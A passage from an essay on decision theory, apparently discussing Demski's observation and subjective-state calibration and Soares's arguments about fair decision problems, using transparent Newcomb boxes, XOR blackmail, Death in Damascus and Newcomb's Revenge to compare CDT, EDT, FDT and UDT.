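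He defines a decision procedure as a function from decision-points to acts, and a decision problem as a function from decision procedures to results:

$$d:\ \text{decision-point} \mapsto \text{act} \qquad\qquad P:\ d \mapsto (\text{utility},\ \text{world})$$

The "world" is a record of what happened, including which act the agent chose, and the function may involve chance. To put an agent into a problem, we insert her procedure and calculate the result. With an infallible predictor, the usual version of the transparent boxes works like this:

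1. Run the procedure on a decision-point where the large box is full.
2. If it returns "leave the small box", fill the large box. Otherwise leave the large box empty.
3. Run the procedure on a decision-point that describes what the agent now really sees.
4. Record what she does and how much she gets.

The problem may involve running the procedure any number of times, but not reading its source code. Like the test for decision-determined problems, this rule excludes a sponsor who pays every follower of FDT regardless of what they do.

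However, a sponsor could get around the ban without reading any source code. He could give each agent a hundred textbook cases and pay only the agents whose answers all match FDT's. Demski says we can forbid problems that depend on more than one decision-point, but that would also exclude the predictor with the transparent boxes.

### Two definitions of calibration

Demski says it seems "deeply unfair" to expect the right answer from an agent whose beliefs don't match what happens when we insert her procedure. He offers two ways to make this precise.

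For *observation calibration*, every run of the procedure has to go with an observation, and the agent remembers nothing else. Let $P_d(E \mid o)$ be the real probability of event $E$, given observation $o$, when procedure $d$ is in the problem. The problem is calibrated for $d$ if the agent's beliefs satisfy

$$b_o(E) = P_d(E \mid o) \quad \text{whenever } P_d(o) > 0.$$

Her estimates of utility must be accurate in the same way. If an observation never occurs, the condition doesn't restrict what she would believe if she made it.

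The transparent boxes problem is calibrated for CDT. An infallible predictor finds that a CDT agent would take both boxes on seeing the large one full, so he leaves it empty. The agent sees an empty box and correctly believes that it is empty. She never actually sees a full one, so her beliefs in that case don't matter. If the predictor errs 1% of the time, she sometimes does see a full box, and she correctly believes that it is full. The same steps show that the problem is calibrated for UDT.

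The smoking lesion is different because the agent holds the false belief at a decision she really makes. She believes that 90% of smokers like her have the lesion. But if agents like her use CDT, they all smoke, and only 50% of them have the lesion.

This definition is awkward for EDT. If a follower of EDT is certain to abstain, her calibrated probability of smoking is zero, so EDT can't assign a value to smoking. Demski considers three remedies:

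- EDT never recommends an act that has zero probability. Whoever sets the problem could then force her to do anything by telling her that she won't do anything else.
- Every act has a small chance of happening by accident. Demski thinks this is a good option.
- Only her beliefs about things other than her own acts have to be calibrated.

In the smoking lesion, the second remedy gives the same answer as the tickle defence. If people with and without the lesion are equally likely to smoke by accident, half of the accidental smokers have it. A calibrated follower of EDT then expects the same risk of cancer whatever she does, so she smokes.

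*Subjective-state calibration* is stricter, because it also covers what an agent believes while the predictor is imagining her. Any beliefs she has during a run of the problem must match how things really are in the runs where she has them. The usual version of the transparent boxes fails this test for CDT, because an infallible predictor runs CDT on the belief that the large box is full, and for a CDT agent it never is.

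We can repair the problem by having the imagined agent believe only that she sees what *appears* to be a full box. She then has to work out how likely the box is to be real. If followers of CDT always took both boxes, they would see an apparently full box only in the predictor's imagination. As with the note in Bomb, even a follower of CDT who knew this would have a reason to take one box if she cared about her real counterpart.

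Once she takes one box, though, she sees a full box both in the forecast and in reality. Her beliefs then depend on how an agent should divide her confidence between two indistinguishable situations, as in the case of the captive and the coloured lights. Demski considers it a disadvantage that the definition requires a view on this. The definition also makes irrelevant simulations matter, because the real agent may have to change her beliefs if the predictor imagines her in some other situation and does nothing with the result.

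### Does calibration favour UDT?

Demski prefers observation calibration because it seems to cover more problems, though he says he could come to think the definitions are equally general. If we accept observation calibration and score procedures by their average results, UDT does best with transparent boxes, since everyone's beliefs are accurate and people who leave the small box end up richer.

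A follower of CDT can agree that the problem is calibrated for her and still reject the average as a measure, as MacAskill does in Bomb. If the problem is calibrated, nobody has misled her, but we still have to decide whether to judge her act or her policy.

UDT also needs the agent's starting probabilities, which the problem doesn't supply because a decision-point contains only her present beliefs. Demski concedes that UDT therefore provides a best procedure for each observation-calibrated problem, but no single procedure that is best for all of them. EDT needs only the decision-point, and CDT needs the decision-point and causal information.

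He has a further argument that doesn't depend on which definition we choose. An agent is a collection of decisions that serve a common purpose, as an animal's heart and teeth both help to keep it alive. Good advice shouldn't set those decisions against each other. With transparent boxes, the agent who sees a full box gains $1,000 by taking everything, but this policy costs the agent who sees an empty box $1 million. If the two agents want the same thing, the policy sets them against each other.

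Demski admits he hasn't fully worked this out. His proposal also allows an agent to care only about what happens in the real world, whichever world that turns out to be. Such an agent, on seeing a full box, has no reason to make sacrifices for someone who would have seen an empty one. So a selfish two-boxer need not be inconsistent. The argument turns a dispute about what is rational into one about what she wants.

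### Making bad outcomes impossible

If an agent doesn't fit a scenario, we can't fairly blame her for what she would do in it. Demski goes further and says that not fitting is a strong sign in favour of the agent's decision procedure, though there are exceptions. The idea comes from Nate Soares's side of the MIRI correspondence *Decisions are for making bad outcomes inconsistent*.

Soares imagines an agent who can take $1 or $100. There is a tiny chance that a cosmic ray will strike her brain and make her do the opposite of what she would normally do, in which case she will need a $1,000 hospital visit. She is told that she takes the $100 if and only if a ray has struck her. A follower of EDT infers that taking the $100 means a net loss of $900, so she takes the $1. She therefore takes the $100 only when a ray strikes, and what she was told is true. Followers of CDT and FDT take the $100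 anyway, which makes it false.

Soares concludes that we run a decision procedure to make bad futures impossible, or at least very unlikely. No one can control followers of CDT or FDT by telling them such a story, which is a virtue of both theories. The case is also a version of the smoking lesion problem that followers of EDT can be in, because the only people who take the $100 by accident are those with bad news coming.

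But followers of CDT do well here because they leave with $100, and being a bad fit isn't enough by itself. Suppose an agent always does the opposite of what she is told she will do. If someone tells her that she will take the $100, she takes the $1. The description is false of her too, but she leaves with $99 less than followers of CDT do.

The correspondence also discusses Death in Damascus, another case where failing to fit the scenario doesn't help the agent. Death has predicted which city the agent will be in and will meet her there. She can stay in Damascus or pay to travel to Aleppo. Under CDT, she should choose whichever city she doesn't expect to be in, so she can't both know what she will do and follow CDT. Soares's anonymous correspondent suspects that the problem therefore can't arise for a rational agent, and that what CDT recommends in it doesn't matter. Soares replies that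 a machine following the CDT formula exactly would crash or get stuck in a loop. This wouldn't protect the machine, since Death can still wait wherever it is.

Transparent boxes with an infallible predictor are a third kind of exception. A two-boxer can't find herself in front of a full large box, though she would very much like to. An agent's inability to be in a scenario counts in favour of her procedure only if she gets something better instead. To know that, we have to correct the description of the scenario and see how she does.

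Followers of FDT can be in the Bomb scenario, so a defender of FDT can't dismiss it in this way. Because the predictor occasionally errs, a follower of FDT can read the note, and her resulting belief about the bomb is true.

### Can an agent contradict her own situation?

Soares's argument is harder to accept when the agent has already observed what she is supposed to make impossible. In his example, XOR blackmail, a house may have termites that would cost its owner $1,000,000. An honest and accurate predictor, who knows whether it does, sends her a letter asking for $1,000 only if exactly one of two things is true:

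- There are no termites, and she will pay on receiving the letter.
- There are termites, and she won't pay on receiving it.

After reading the letter, a follower of EDT reasons that if she pays, there are no termites, so she pays. But paying doesn't affect whether the house has termites. Suppose 1% of houses have them and the predictor is perfect. People who would pay lose 0.01 × $1,000,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $10,990 on average, and people who would refuse lose $10,000. Followers of CDT and FDT refuse to pay.

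The predictor has to imagine the owner holding the letter in a house without termites. If she would refuse, that situation can never occur. Soares says that an agent should still be ready to contradict that situation, because doing so "never works, but it always would've worked, which is sufficient".

Soares's correspondent worries, among other things, that problems with perfect predictors may contradict themselves. Soares answers that this problem works just as well with a 99% accurate predictor, and that every decision problem contains impossible branches, since the agent will perform only one of the acts she considers.

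The correspondent also suggests that refusing is the best strategy at the start but paying is best once the letter has arrived. Soares says that anyone who pays is wasting $1,000, whatever she has learned. A two-boxer could say the same of an agent who sees that the box is full and leaves the $1,000 beside it. Soares can reply that the agent's policy affects whether the box is full but not whether there are termites. This difference is real, but only someone who already evaluates policies will think it matters after the agent has seen the box.

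Finally, the correspondent says that someone who cares only about how her own life goes from now on should follow CDT, even if FDT was best beforehand. Soares replies that she should at least commit now to acting like a follower of FDT in problems that begin in the future. To show that this isn't enough, he describes a researcher who already has a copy of an AI system's source code. The researcher can release a virus that would cost the researcher and the system $150 million each, and will do so only if confident that the system will pay $100 million to stop it. A system that follows CDT pays, even if it had a chance to commit to refusing once the researcher had the code. Soares means the example for people who haven't yet made up their minds, and admits that no such example would persuade a committed follower of CDT, because her theory is consistent.

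Demski's definition runs a procedure on a *description* of a situation, and the description may be false. This answers another objection, that nobody can make her own situation inconsistent because any situation she is in must be possible. If an agent's procedure refuses to pay, the predictor never sends the letter to a house without termites, so a description in which she receives the letter in such a house is false.

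### Is Newcomb's Revenge calibrated?

Demski doesn't apply his definitions to Newcomb's Revenge, where a predictor rewards people who would take both boxes in the ordinary Newcomb problem. His definitions seem to lead to opposite verdicts on this problem.

The Revenge can be written as a function that runs the agent's procedure on a description of the ordinary problem, fills the opaque box if the answer is "both", and then runs the procedure on a true description of the Revenge. It doesn't read source code. The agent who actually chooses has accurate beliefs, including the belief that her box is probably empty if she is a one-boxer. Nobody in the Revenge actually faces the ordinary problem, so observation calibration doesn't restrict what the imagined agent believes. By this definition, Schwarz's case is calibrated for CDT, EDT and FDT, and one-boxers can't say that it misdescribes their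 situation.

Subjective-state calibration rules out the Revenge if the predictor works by simulation. The imagined agent believes that she will receive whatever is in the boxes in front of her, which is false in every run. If we correct her beliefs, a follower of FDT no longer loses anything in the Revenge, as we saw earlier.

A defender of FDT can't easily exclude the Revenge and keep the usual version of the transparent boxes. Subjective-state calibration excludes both, because the predictor in the transparent boxes makes the imagined agent believe in a million that may not exist, while observation calibration allows both. She can still say that a follower of UDT who had given the Revenge a high enough starting probability would have lost nothing. But observation calibration doesn't check starting probabilities, so an agent can be right about everything she really observes and still be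 poorly prepared for the problem she is in.

She might add a rule that the predictor may ask only about observations the agent has some chance of making. A two-boxer sees a full transparent box whenever a fallible predictor mistakenly predicts one-boxing, whereas nobody in the Revenge ever faces the ordinary problem. The rule therefore separates the two cases, but only if the predictor is fallible. If he never errs, a two-boxer never sees the full box, and the rule excludes the transparent boxes as well. It would be strange if a problem were fair with a predictor who errs once in a trillion trillion forecasts and unfair with one who never errs.
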